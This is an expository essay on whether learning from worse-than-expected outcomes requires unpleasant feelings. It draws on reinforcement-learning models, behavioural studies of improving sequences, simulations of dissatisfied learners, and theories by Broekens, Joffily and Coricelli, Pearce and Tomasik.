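new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × prediction error + new expected rise

If the reward rises by 1 every day, the learner comes to expect that rise, and its prediction error settles at zero even though the rewards keep rising.

When the growth stops, the learner expects a rise of 1 and gets none, so its error is −1. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a trend rate of 0.1, the next errors are −1.4 and about −1.5. The errors grow at first because the learner keeps adding a rise that no longer comes. All its errors after the growth stops add up to −10, since each one changes the expected rise by a tenth of its size and the expected rise has to fall from 1 to 0. For the same reason, its errors while learning the growth added up to +10, so the two totals cancel.

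Slower growth is enough to produce a negative prediction error. If a learner expects its reward to rise by 1 each day and the rise falls to 0.6, the first error is −0.4, even though that day's reward is the best the learner has ever had. Someone who has received a 5% raise every year may well be disappointed by 2%.

A still better learner might predict the slowdown and have no error when it came. But better prediction doesn't bring back the run of pleasant surprises, because an accurate learner's errors average zero however fast its rewards rise. Random variation in reward, which wouldn't have caused shortfalls for the slower learner, now produces negative errors about half the time. So steady improvement prevents shortfalls only for a learner that doesn't fully predict the improvement.

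Rising rewards can even be bad news. In an example from Daswani and Leike, Alice joins a trial of a drug that gives increasing pleasure with use but damages quality of life in the long run. She doesn't know whether she is getting the drug or a placebo. When an injection brings intense pleasure, she learns that she is probably in the drug group.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Alice values her future at 100 with the placebo and 40 with the drug, and thinks the two equally likely, so her estimate is 70. If an injection brings a pleasure of 5 and convinces her that she is getting the drug, her prediction error is 5 + 40 − 70 = −25. Every outcome is positive and the pleasure is increasing, but she has still lost something she expected. Daswani and Leike add that, conversely, hard labour can bring happiness to someone who expects a good harvest from it.

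### Do people like improvement for its own sake?

People do seem to respond to the speed of improvement. Hsee and Abelson (1991) proposed in *Velocity Relation* that satisfaction depends on how fast an outcome is changing as well as on its level. In one of their studies, people played a game in which the chance of winning rose or fell at one of three speeds. Players were more satisfied when the chance rose than when it fell, and this difference was larger when the chance changed faster.

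A learner that tracks only the level would behave like this, because its steady error is proportional to the rate of growth. A learner that tracks the trend would enjoy a faster rise at first and then get used to it. A short game can't easily distinguish the two. *The Relative Weighting of Position and Velocity in Satisfaction*, a questionnaire study by the same researchers with Peter Salovey, found that the rate of change mattered more when the question described the outcome as a change than as a level. So people don't seem to give improvement a fixed weight.

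People also choose sequences that improve. In *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, Loewenstein and Prelec (1993) asked 95 Harvard students about free dinners. Of the 86% who preferred a fancy French restaurant to a local Greek one, 80% wanted the French dinner in one month rather than two. But when they had to schedule both, 57% put the Greek dinner first and saved the French one for the second month. Presenting the dinners as a sequence made many of them willing to wait for the better one.

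Loewenstein and Prelec list several possible reasons why people prefer sequences that improve. One is the pleasure of looking forward to the best part. Another is that people adapt to what they have and dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so an improving sequence feels like a series of gains and a declining one like a series of losses. In this second explanation, people behave like the level-tracking learner with an extra penalty for shortfalls.

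People show the same preference with wages. *Conflicting motives in evaluations of sequences* (Frederick and Loewenstein, 2008) cites a study in which 83% of people preferred a salary that rose from $23,000 to $27,000 over five years to one that fell from $27,000 to $23,000. Both pay the same in total, but a worker on the falling salary could save the extra money from the early years, spend it later, and keep the interest.

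The preference for improvement weakens or disappears when people are asked in other ways. Frederick and Loewenstein told 181 students that one laboratory would pay $2,000 immediately and $1,000 a year later for taking part in a study. Another would pay $1,000 immediately, and the students had to say what payment a year later would make the two offers equally good. Anyone who valued improvement for its own sake should have accepted less than $2,000. The average answer was $2,711, and only four students gave a figure below $2,000. In another study, 90 students chose how to spread 20 free massages over five years. Most (61%) spread them evenly, 27% took more early, and 12% saved more for later.

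People also may not feel the contrasts they expect to feel. Frederick and Loewenstein cite an experiment in which people who ate two jellybeans in a row expected the first to affect their enjoyment of the second, but it didn't. That may be because eating one jellybean gives people little reason to predict the taste of the next, so the second violated no prediction. Rats that had drunk strong sugar water from the same tube for ten days had a much firmer expectation. The jellybean experiment is therefore weak evidence against disappointment, but it shows that a preference for improving sequences needn't come from accurate knowledge of one's own feelings.

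Frederick and Loewenstein suggest that people also like a rising wage because they extrapolate. They may see 2, 3, 4 and imagine 5 coming next, even if the experimenter tells them that the sequence ends at 4. People who track the trend in this way would like a rising wage partly because they expect further rises, and they would be the most disappointed when the wage levelled off.

### Why a learner might do better dissatisfied

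If adaptation and rising standards cost people so much satisfaction, why did they evolve? Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, looked for an answer by simulating simple learners. Each learner lived in a small artificial world and adjusted its behaviour to maximise a "subjective reward":

subjective reward = w₁ × reward + w₂ × (reward − expectation) + w₃ × (reward − aspiration)

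The expectation is what the learner has come to predict for that action, and the aspiration is a standard the designer sets. The team tried many combinations of the three weights and the aspiration, and recorded which learners collected the most actual reward.

In one grid world of 49 squares, food in one square gave 1 point per step, and a learner that found it could stay there. Over 2,500 steps, the best learner guided only by actual reward collected 1,322 points on average, while the best one guided only by its aspiration of 0.9 collected 2,097.

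It did so because every empty square disappointed it. An empty square gave 0, which was 0.9 below the agent's aspiration, so the agent came to rate that square below any it hadn't tried and kept moving to new ones until it found the food. The ordinary learner rated new squares the same as those it had found empty, so it wandered at random.

Dissatisfaction also helped when the food moved every 1,250 steps. The ordinary learner valued the old spot so highly that it was slow to leave, and it collected 840 points over 5,000 steps. A learner with an aspiration collected 2,669, and one that also compared rewards with its expectations collected 2,846. Getting used to the food kept these two learners from valuing the spot too highly, so they left sooner when the food disappeared. This is similar to Papini's proposal that frustration makes mammals abandon a failed food source, but here the benefit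 comes from getting used to the food as well as from reacting to its loss.

Aspirations that are too low hurt performance. A learner with an aspiration of −0.1 gets a subjective reward of +0.1 for standing in an empty square, so it will probably never find the food. It resembles the permanent pessimist described earlier, which never had a negative error but had no basis for choosing sensibly. Very high aspirations also reduced performance, and they made the learners very unhappy by the team's measure.

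In one simulation, learners chose among ten options whose average payouts drifted at random. The best learner started with an aspiration of 1.5 and raised it by 0.005 at every step. It collected about 34,600 points on average, compared with 32,200 for one that learned only from actual reward and 30,900 for one with a fixed aspiration. The best learner's rewards rose over time, but its aspiration rose faster, so its subjective reward kept falling.

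Whether these learners are unhappy depends on whether their subjective reward is momentary happiness. Dubey and colleagues treat it that way, but say this is a simplification. If a learner's aspiration is 3.5 and its best option gives an average reward of 1, its subjective reward averages −2.5 (before weighting), however long it lives. By Daswani and Leike's definition, the same learner stops being unhappy once it has learned to predict these rewards, since subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change its eventual prediction errors. The simulations show that an aspiration can improve learning, but not that falling short of it must feel bad.

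The simulations also don't show that a learner needs an aspiration. In a version with ten options whose average payouts stayed fixed, the team tested a method called UCB, which favours options it has tried less often because their payouts are less certain. UCB had no aspiration, but it collected 4,876 points, while the learner with a rising aspiration collected 4,796. UCB did worse than the dissatisfied learners after the payouts suddenly changed, but the standard version isn't designed for changing payouts. Dissatisfaction seems to be a simple substitute for keeping track of uncertainty.

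Sometimes the dissatisfaction brought no benefit. When all ten options gave nearly the same reward, learners with aspirations collected no more than the ordinary one and were dissatisfied throughout. In a larger grid that sent the learner back to the start whenever it reached the food, a fixed aspiration taught the learner to avoid the food, because the starting squares had come to seem so bad. Cutting the aspiration by 10% halfway through the learner's life prevented this, raised its average total from 132 points to 145, and left it with less to be dissatisfied about.

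## Arguments over whether a worse-than-expected signal must feel bad

Dubey and colleagues' simulated learners collected more food when every empty square disappointed them, but whether they were unhappy depends on what unhappiness is. Some researchers think unhappiness is a negative prediction error, or something very close to it. If they are right, almost any learner with accurate expectations in an uncertain world will sometimes be unhappy, however good its rewards are. Others, including Pearce, think feelings have their own neutral point, and an error only moves the learner up or down the scale of feeling.

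### Theories in which the error is the feeling

Hyvärinen's *Painful intelligence* (2022) uses AI as a model of the human mind. It assumes that suffering comes mainly from frustration, the failure to get a goal or reward that one wanted or expected. The simplest measure of frustration is the size of a negative prediction error. Bad news about later rewards also counts as frustration, so a cleaning robot is frustrated as soon as it finds the door to a dusty room locked.

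One chapter, *Frustration due to reward prediction error*, concludes that learning algorithms need repeated frustration and that "intelligence may not be possible without some frustration". A robot too simple to expect anything might enjoy every speck of dust it found, but once it can predict, it can be disappointed when it finds less than it expected.

This conclusion depends on the book's starting assumption that frustration is getting less than one expects. Even accurate learners sometimes get less than they expect, so under that assumption they are sometimes frustrated. But the argument gives no reason to think that a shortfall has to feel bad.

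The chapter does give one reason for making expectation the dividing line. If low rewards in themselves caused suffering, we would need to know how low a reward must be, and the learner's expectation provides a threshold. But an animal's body could also set the threshold, for example at a certain level of hunger or injury. A toothache can still hurt on its hundredth day, even when the person wakes up expecting exactly that pain.

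Broekens (2018), in *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, avoids the toothache problem by distinguishing emotions from sensations. In his theory, pain, hunger and sweetness are hard-wired sensations, which can be pleasant or unpleasant without being emotions. Emotions are reactions to a change in one's situation. Joy is a positive temporal difference error, distress is a negative one, and the size of the error determines how strong the emotion is. Fear is distress about an imagined future. Broekens's six-year-old son looks into a ravine without fear because he doesn't imagine falling. The boy's mother does imagine it, so her estimate of how things are going drops, and she holds on to him tightly.

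Broekens argues that prediction errors and emotions both respond to how much better or worse things have become, both change later behaviour, and both help an animal to survive. But two things can be alike in all these ways without being the same. For example, a fuel gauge and a driver's worry about running out of petrol both respond to an emptying tank, and both lead to a stop at a petrol station.

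Broekens also accepts that animals could in principle learn complex behaviour without emotions. The theory's link between the two is based on the fact that animals that learn this way, such as birds and mammals, do show emotions. This is a reason to expect prediction errors and emotions to go together in those animals, but a weak reason to think that no learner could have one without the other.

Even if Broekens is right, a good outcome needn't become bad overall. A monkey that expects ten drops of juice and gets six would feel distress at the shortfall and pleasure at the taste. Under the theory, the distress is unavoidable, but it may be weaker than the pleasure.

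A case from Daswani and Leike is awkward for any theory that identifies happiness with prediction error. Their airline passenger got a free drink just as the crew announced that the engines had failed. If she had been convinced all along that the plane would crash, she learned little from the announcement, so by their definition the drink makes her happy. Most people would say that she is in a terrible state. Broekens's theory of fear doesn't obviously help, because it also implies that fear disappears once someone has fully taken the bad outcome into account.

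### Feeling good when predictions improve

Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, connect feelings to predictions about everything a creature senses, not just its rewards. Free energy roughly measures how badly the creature's model of the world accounts for what it senses, and it is never lower than the surprise of those sensations. In their theory, valence is the rate at which free energy falls. A creature feels good while its predictions are improving and bad while they are getting worse. Disappointment occurs when the predictions go from improving to worsening.

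Using surprise as a rough stand-in for free energy shows how this account differs from the prediction-error theories. Surprise, measured in bits of information, is higher for less likely events. It is about 3.3 for an event with a 10% chance and about 0.15 for one with a 90% chance. Suppose a game pays 10 nine times out of ten and otherwise nothing. After a run of wins, a miss raises the player's surprise by about 3.2 bits, so on this account it feels bad. If the game instead pays 10 only once in ten plays, the win is the surprising event, so the win feels bad.

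Joffily and Coricelli accept this consequence. In their theory, violated expectations always feel bad, and pleasant surprises mix bad feelings with good ones. If an old friend who lives far away appears at the door, the visit violates our expectations about where people are, which is unpleasant. It also fulfils a more abstract expectation of being close to the people we love, which is pleasant. We mainly notice the pleasant feeling.

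This explanation is hard to test because a pleasant event may always fulfil some expectation. Joffily and Coricelli reply that researchers should first specify what a creature's model of the world contains and then test the theory on that model. On the simplest reading, the gambling experiments count against the theory, because unlikely wins pleased students more than likely ones.

An accurate learner can also sometimes avoid bad feelings under this theory. In the game that pays 6 or 10 with equal odds, each payout has a surprise of exactly 1 bit once the player knows the odds, so surprise stays constant and every payout is neutral. By Daswani and Leike's definition, the same player is unhappy half the time. When the odds are uneven, surprise keeps rising and falling, so the player will have some bad moments under either theory.

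*What is mood?*, a later review in the same tradition, ties positive emotions to events that resolve uncertainty and give a feeling of control. When the monkey sees a red light, which means six drops of juice instead of ten, the prediction error is −2, but the light removes all doubt about how much juice is coming. If resolving uncertainty were enough for a good feeling, the light should be pleasant. But the light gives no control, so it's unclear what the review predicts. Still, if theories imply opposite feelings for the same event, they can't all be right, and the learning rule isn't enough to choose between them.

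### Pearce's scale without a bad end

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert compared emotion to a compass, and warned that "a compass that is perpetually stuck on north is worthless". Pearce replies in an online essay, BLTC's *Life in the Far North*, that a compass can work anywhere on the map. People with severe chronic depression may never be happy, but some of their days are less terrible than others, and those differences still motivate them. Hyperthymic people, who are unusually happy nearly all the time without being manic, are also happier on some days than on others.

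Pearce concludes that useful information lies in the differences between feelings, not in their position on the scale. The essay quotes an earlier version of this idea from David Hume, who suggested in 1779 that hungry or tired animals might feel "a diminution of pleasure" instead of pain, and that this would be enough to make them look for what they need.

Suppose a creature expects an outcome of 8 on a scale where 0 is neutral. It can get 6, 8 or 10, which it experiences as moderate, strong and great pleasure.

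| Outcome | Prediction error | Feeling if only the error counts | Feeling on Pearce's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −2 | −2 | 6 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 10 | +2 | +2 | 10 |

When the creature gets 6 instead of the 8 it expected, it can use the difference to lower its expectation, to 7 if its learning rate is 0.5. It learns as much as a creature that felt −2, and enjoys itself throughout. If the shortfall also reduces its pleasure, as in the illustrative formula in the first section, a weight of 1 on the error gives 6 − 2 = 4, which is still pleasant. The weight would have to exceed 3 for the outcome to feel bad.

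Removing the unpleasant end of the scale, with no other change, reduces the most information that a single feeling can carry. Suppose a creature can distinguish 21 levels of feeling, from −10 to +10. Without the negative levels it has 11, and the maximum falls from about 4.4 bits to 3.5. Pearce's proposal allows for this by also extending the pleasant end of the scale.

Pearce also distinguishes the proposal from constant bliss. In *The Abolitionist Project* (2007), a talk on his website HedWeb, he considers wireheading, direct electrical stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres. He argues that uniform pleasure would destroy people's sensitivity to what happens around them, and that people absorbed in it wouldn't want to raise children. Raising the whole scale would let people keep their preferences. Someone who prefers Mozart to Beethoven could still do so and enjoy both far more.

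### Can the neutral point move?

In a task that never ends, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change a learner's eventual prediction errors or choices. The learning rule therefore doesn't determine which outcomes are pleasant. So learning from a shortfall doesn't require a bad feeling, unless the error is defined as the feeling.

It doesn't show that anyone could move the neutral point in a brain. A constant that doesn't change what a learner does might not change how it feels either. Tomasik discusses this problem in *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness*, on the site Reducing Suffering, using an example from the computer scientist Len Schubert. A robot that learns only from pleasure would try to get injured if it enjoyed nursing an injured leg, and would look for danger if it enjoyed escaping injury. If we instead raised all its feelings until none was negative, it might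 still yell for help when it got hurt, and Schubert doubts that we would have removed its pain.

Tomasik, a functionalist, agrees. Functionalists think mental states depend on what they do in the mind, so a difference between happiness and suffering has to appear somewhere in how a creature thinks or acts.

Functionalism doesn't rule out Pearce's proposal, though, because the proposal changes more than the labels on the numbers. A creature that enjoys an outcome of 6 would choose it over nothing, while one that finds it unpleasant would rather skip it. Hyperthymic people differ from depressed people in energy, sleep and interest in things, as well as in reported mood. Tomasik notes that people with different usual levels of happiness can mostly hold down the same jobs, so similar abilities seem compatible with quite different feelings.

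Brains may have a neutral point because neurons can't fire at a negative rate. A brain that represents good and bad with a single group of cells has to keep them firing steadily in neutral conditions, to leave room for a drop. Tomasik suggests that separate systems for reward and punishment use less energy, because both are nearly silent most of the time.

In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, Tomasik describes a model by Nathaniel Daw and colleagues in which the total prediction error is the dopamine signal minus a serotonin signal. Using two signals can take fewer spikes than using one. Suppose an animal has seven neutral moments, one pleasant one and two unpleasant ones. A single group of neurons that fires 10 times at each neutral moment, 20 times at the pleasant one and not at all at the unpleasant ones uses 90 spikes. Two groups, roughly as in the model,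 use 30 if one fires 10 times at each pleasant moment and the other 10 times at each unpleasant one.

If the brain has separate pleasure and punishment systems, "neutral" means that neither is very active, and a shortfall feels bad to the extent that it activates the punishment system. To turn shortfalls into dips in pleasure, as Pearce wants, biologists would have to keep the pleasure system active most of the time and stop shortfalls from activating the punishment system. That might be possible, but it is much harder than adding 100 to a number in a program.

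The existence of very happy people is encouraging but limited evidence. In Pearce and Joy's *The Hedonistic Imperative* (2025), an interview, Pearce cites Jo Cameron, a woman with unusually high wellbeing, and calls for studies of people like her that look for less obvious drawbacks. But high average wellbeing doesn't show that someone never has an unpleasant moment. To support Pearce's proposal, researchers would need to find people who learn normally from shortfalls and don't mind them at all.

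It is even less clear where a neutral point would be for programs. In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, Tomasik asks whether a program that collects positive rewards is having fun, or suffering because it could be getting more. He suggests that for complex agents we might look at whether they behave more like happy or depressed people. Pearce thinks that digital computers can't feel anything, because they can't combine bits of experience into a single mind. *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering* (2020) proposes a design based on the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's definition of suffering, in which an agent suffers when it identifies with a negative state that it can't escape. Many learning programs have one part that chooses actions and another that evaluates them. The paper's hypothesis is that a conscious agent would suffer less if it regarded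 both parts as itself, instead of only the part that acts. Sympathy is a poor guide to whether a machine suffers. Hyvärinen gives the example of a robot called Pat that cleans a building without ever resting, which nobody minds until a designer makes it look like a kitten.

### Is there anything above neutral?

Pearce's scale also assumes that pleasure is more than relief. As Knutsson explains, the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer thought that what we call pleasure is the neutral state, which seems good only by contrast with pain. If that were true, the best possible feeling would be 0, and outcomes of 6, 8 and 10 would feel like −4, −2 and 0, so any shortfall from the best outcome would be painful.

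*The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* defends the more common view, "dimensionalism", that pleasure and pain are opposite ends of one dimension. This view fits ordinary experience better, since someone who isn't hungry or in pain can still enjoy an unexpected piece of music, and it is hard to see what pain the music relieves.

A related objection to Pearce is that people need bad experiences to appreciate good ones. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* reports Pearce's reply that some people are depressed all their lives. If they can be constantly unhappy without any happiness for comparison, he argues, someone could presumably be constantly happy too. He also points out that electrical stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres doesn't become less rewarding over time.

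The argument from depression is only suggestive, because good and bad feelings may not be symmetrical. Evolution may have made pain last longer than pleasure, since an animal that got used to a broken leg might walk on it, while one that got used to a good meal would lose little. The argument does show that a feeling needn't depend on having experienced its opposite.

### Leaving a bad option without feeling bad

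Even if learning doesn't require bad feelings, acting on what one has learned might. Hyvärinen argues that the frustration signal forces an agent to try harder, and Papini hypothesizes that frustration makes mammals abandon a failed food source. Tomasik argues that it is simpler to keep an animal away from fire by making fire painful than by making everything else more pleasant.

One reply is that an agent can also leave because it has a better alternative. Hyvärinen's own chapter describes a learner that estimates the value of each available action and takes the one with the highest estimate, which doesn't require any estimate to be negative.

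Suppose a diner expects a meal worth 10 at one café and 8 at another, and then meals at the first drop to 5. The diner will switch to the second café once their estimate for the first falls below 8, even though no meal was unpleasant. With a higher learning rate, the diner would switch sooner.

A diner who doesn't know of another café has nothing to compare this one with. Agents can avoid this problem by giving untried options high estimates, as some of the learning programs described earlier do. They then leave because somewhere else might be better, rather than because staying hurts.

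Animals and people sometimes learn better from punishment or negative feedback than from rewards or positive feedback, but the advantage seems to come from the information in the feedback, which a smaller pleasure could also carry. Tomasik quotes a review in which rats learned to choose between two options faster when researchers only punished wrong choices than when they only rewarded right ones. People learning to sort things into two categories also did better with negative feedback. With only two categories, a learner told "wrong" can infer the right answer, whereas a learner told "right" may just have made a lucky guess. A study with four categories found no difference between positive and negative feedback.

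### What would be lost in urgency

A dip in pleasure might still be less effective than pain, possibly because people often judge differences in proportion to the amounts involved. A payout of 6 instead of 10 is 40% less, while 106 instead of 110 is under 4% less. A program that subtracts exactly would treat the two shortfalls alike, but a brain that responds to proportions might hardly notice the second. To keep the same urgency, the descendants Pearce imagines would need larger differences between their pleasures as well as a higher starting point.

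Joffily and Coricelli's simulations suggest another drawback of lacking negative feelings. Their agent learned how often a slot machine paid out $1 over 320 plays. The chance was 50% for the first 100 plays, switched between 90% and 10% every 20 plays for the next 120, and then returned to 50%. An agent with no emotional signals settled on an estimate of 50% and missed the changes. The researchers then gave it a slightly negative "mood", which made it less sure of its estimates and so more responsive to recent results. It then followed the changes, and followed them faster when each bad moment also increased its uncertainty. A positive mood has the opposite effect in their model because it makes the agent rely more on the past, so permanently cheerful people might be slow to notice changes in their world.

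But this "mood" is just a number that controls how uncertain the agent is. Another agent in the same study tracked the changes without emotional signals by directly estimating how unstable the machine was, but it had to keep track of three unknown quantities instead of two. The simulation shows that a signal resembling a bad feeling can substitute for a more complicated calculation, much as dissatisfaction did for Dubey and colleagues' learners.

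Pearce thinks that cheerfulness speeds people up, because happier people tend to explore more and are less likely to get stuck in a rut. Experimenters could test this by comparing how quickly hyperthymic people and others leave an option whose rewards start to shrink.

Emergencies are the hardest case for Pearce. Someone with a hand on a hot stove needs to drop everything else, and a slight fall from bliss may not be enough to make them do it. Tomasik guesses that a functioning civilisation will always need some systems that respond to bad news much as animals respond to pain, although he thinks it could have far less suffering than ours. The case for needing pain is much weaker when a good outcome could have been better, as with a disappointing meal, because the diner usually has time to compare cafés.

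### Bad in part, good overall

The contrast with what one expected might itself be unpleasant, even during a pleasant experience. Students who won money but could have won a larger amount often said they felt both good and bad. Broekens's theory allows for such mixed feelings, and so does Joffily and Coricelli's, in which an event can feel good at one level of the mind and bad at another.

In the example with outcomes of 6, 8 and 10, a disappointing 6 felt like 4. The shortfall might have reduced the pleasure from 6 points to 4 without adding anything unpleasant, which is what Hume and Pearce had in mind. Or the creature might still have had all 6 points of pleasure, together with 2 points of displeasure. The students seem to have both lost some pleasure and felt some displeasure.

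Biologists could remove the displeasure and keep the learning only if the two can be separated. *Neural correlates of frustration* (2005), a brain-imaging study of people who missed out on money, starts from the idea that a missing reward produces both a signal that drives learning and an emotional reaction. Activity in the ventral striatum fell when the money didn't come, as prediction-error theory implies. If the emotional reaction has a different source in the brain, it might be possible to reduce it separately. But even if the two effects are distinct, neither may be able to occur without the other.

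Whether the mixed state counts as suffering depends on the definition. Under Metzinger's definition, a small regret that the creature can easily put aside wouldn't count. Tomasik discusses a Buddhist view on which a creature suffers whenever it craves a change in its state, so someone who enjoys a 6 or an 8 but longs for a 10 is suffering. Pearce rejects this view and thinks people could keep all kinds of desires without suffering. Tomasik objects that the Buddhist view allows only "bad" and "not bad", whereas people also distinguish intense pleasure from merely not being in pain.

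Pearce usually sets the line at the neutral point, or "hedonic zero". A 6 that feels like a 4 because of disappointment is still well above it. But Pearce also says he wants to eliminate disappointment and "even the faintest twinge of regret", so a world of mildly disappointing pleasures wouldn't fully satisfy him.

A runner may enjoy a race despite sore legs. She would get rid of the soreness if she could, but she would rather run with it than stay at home. If disappointment over a good outcome is like that, it is unpleasant in itself but part of an experience worth having. People who weigh pleasures against pains can easily accept such disappointment, but those who think no pleasure can make up for even a slight pain cannot.
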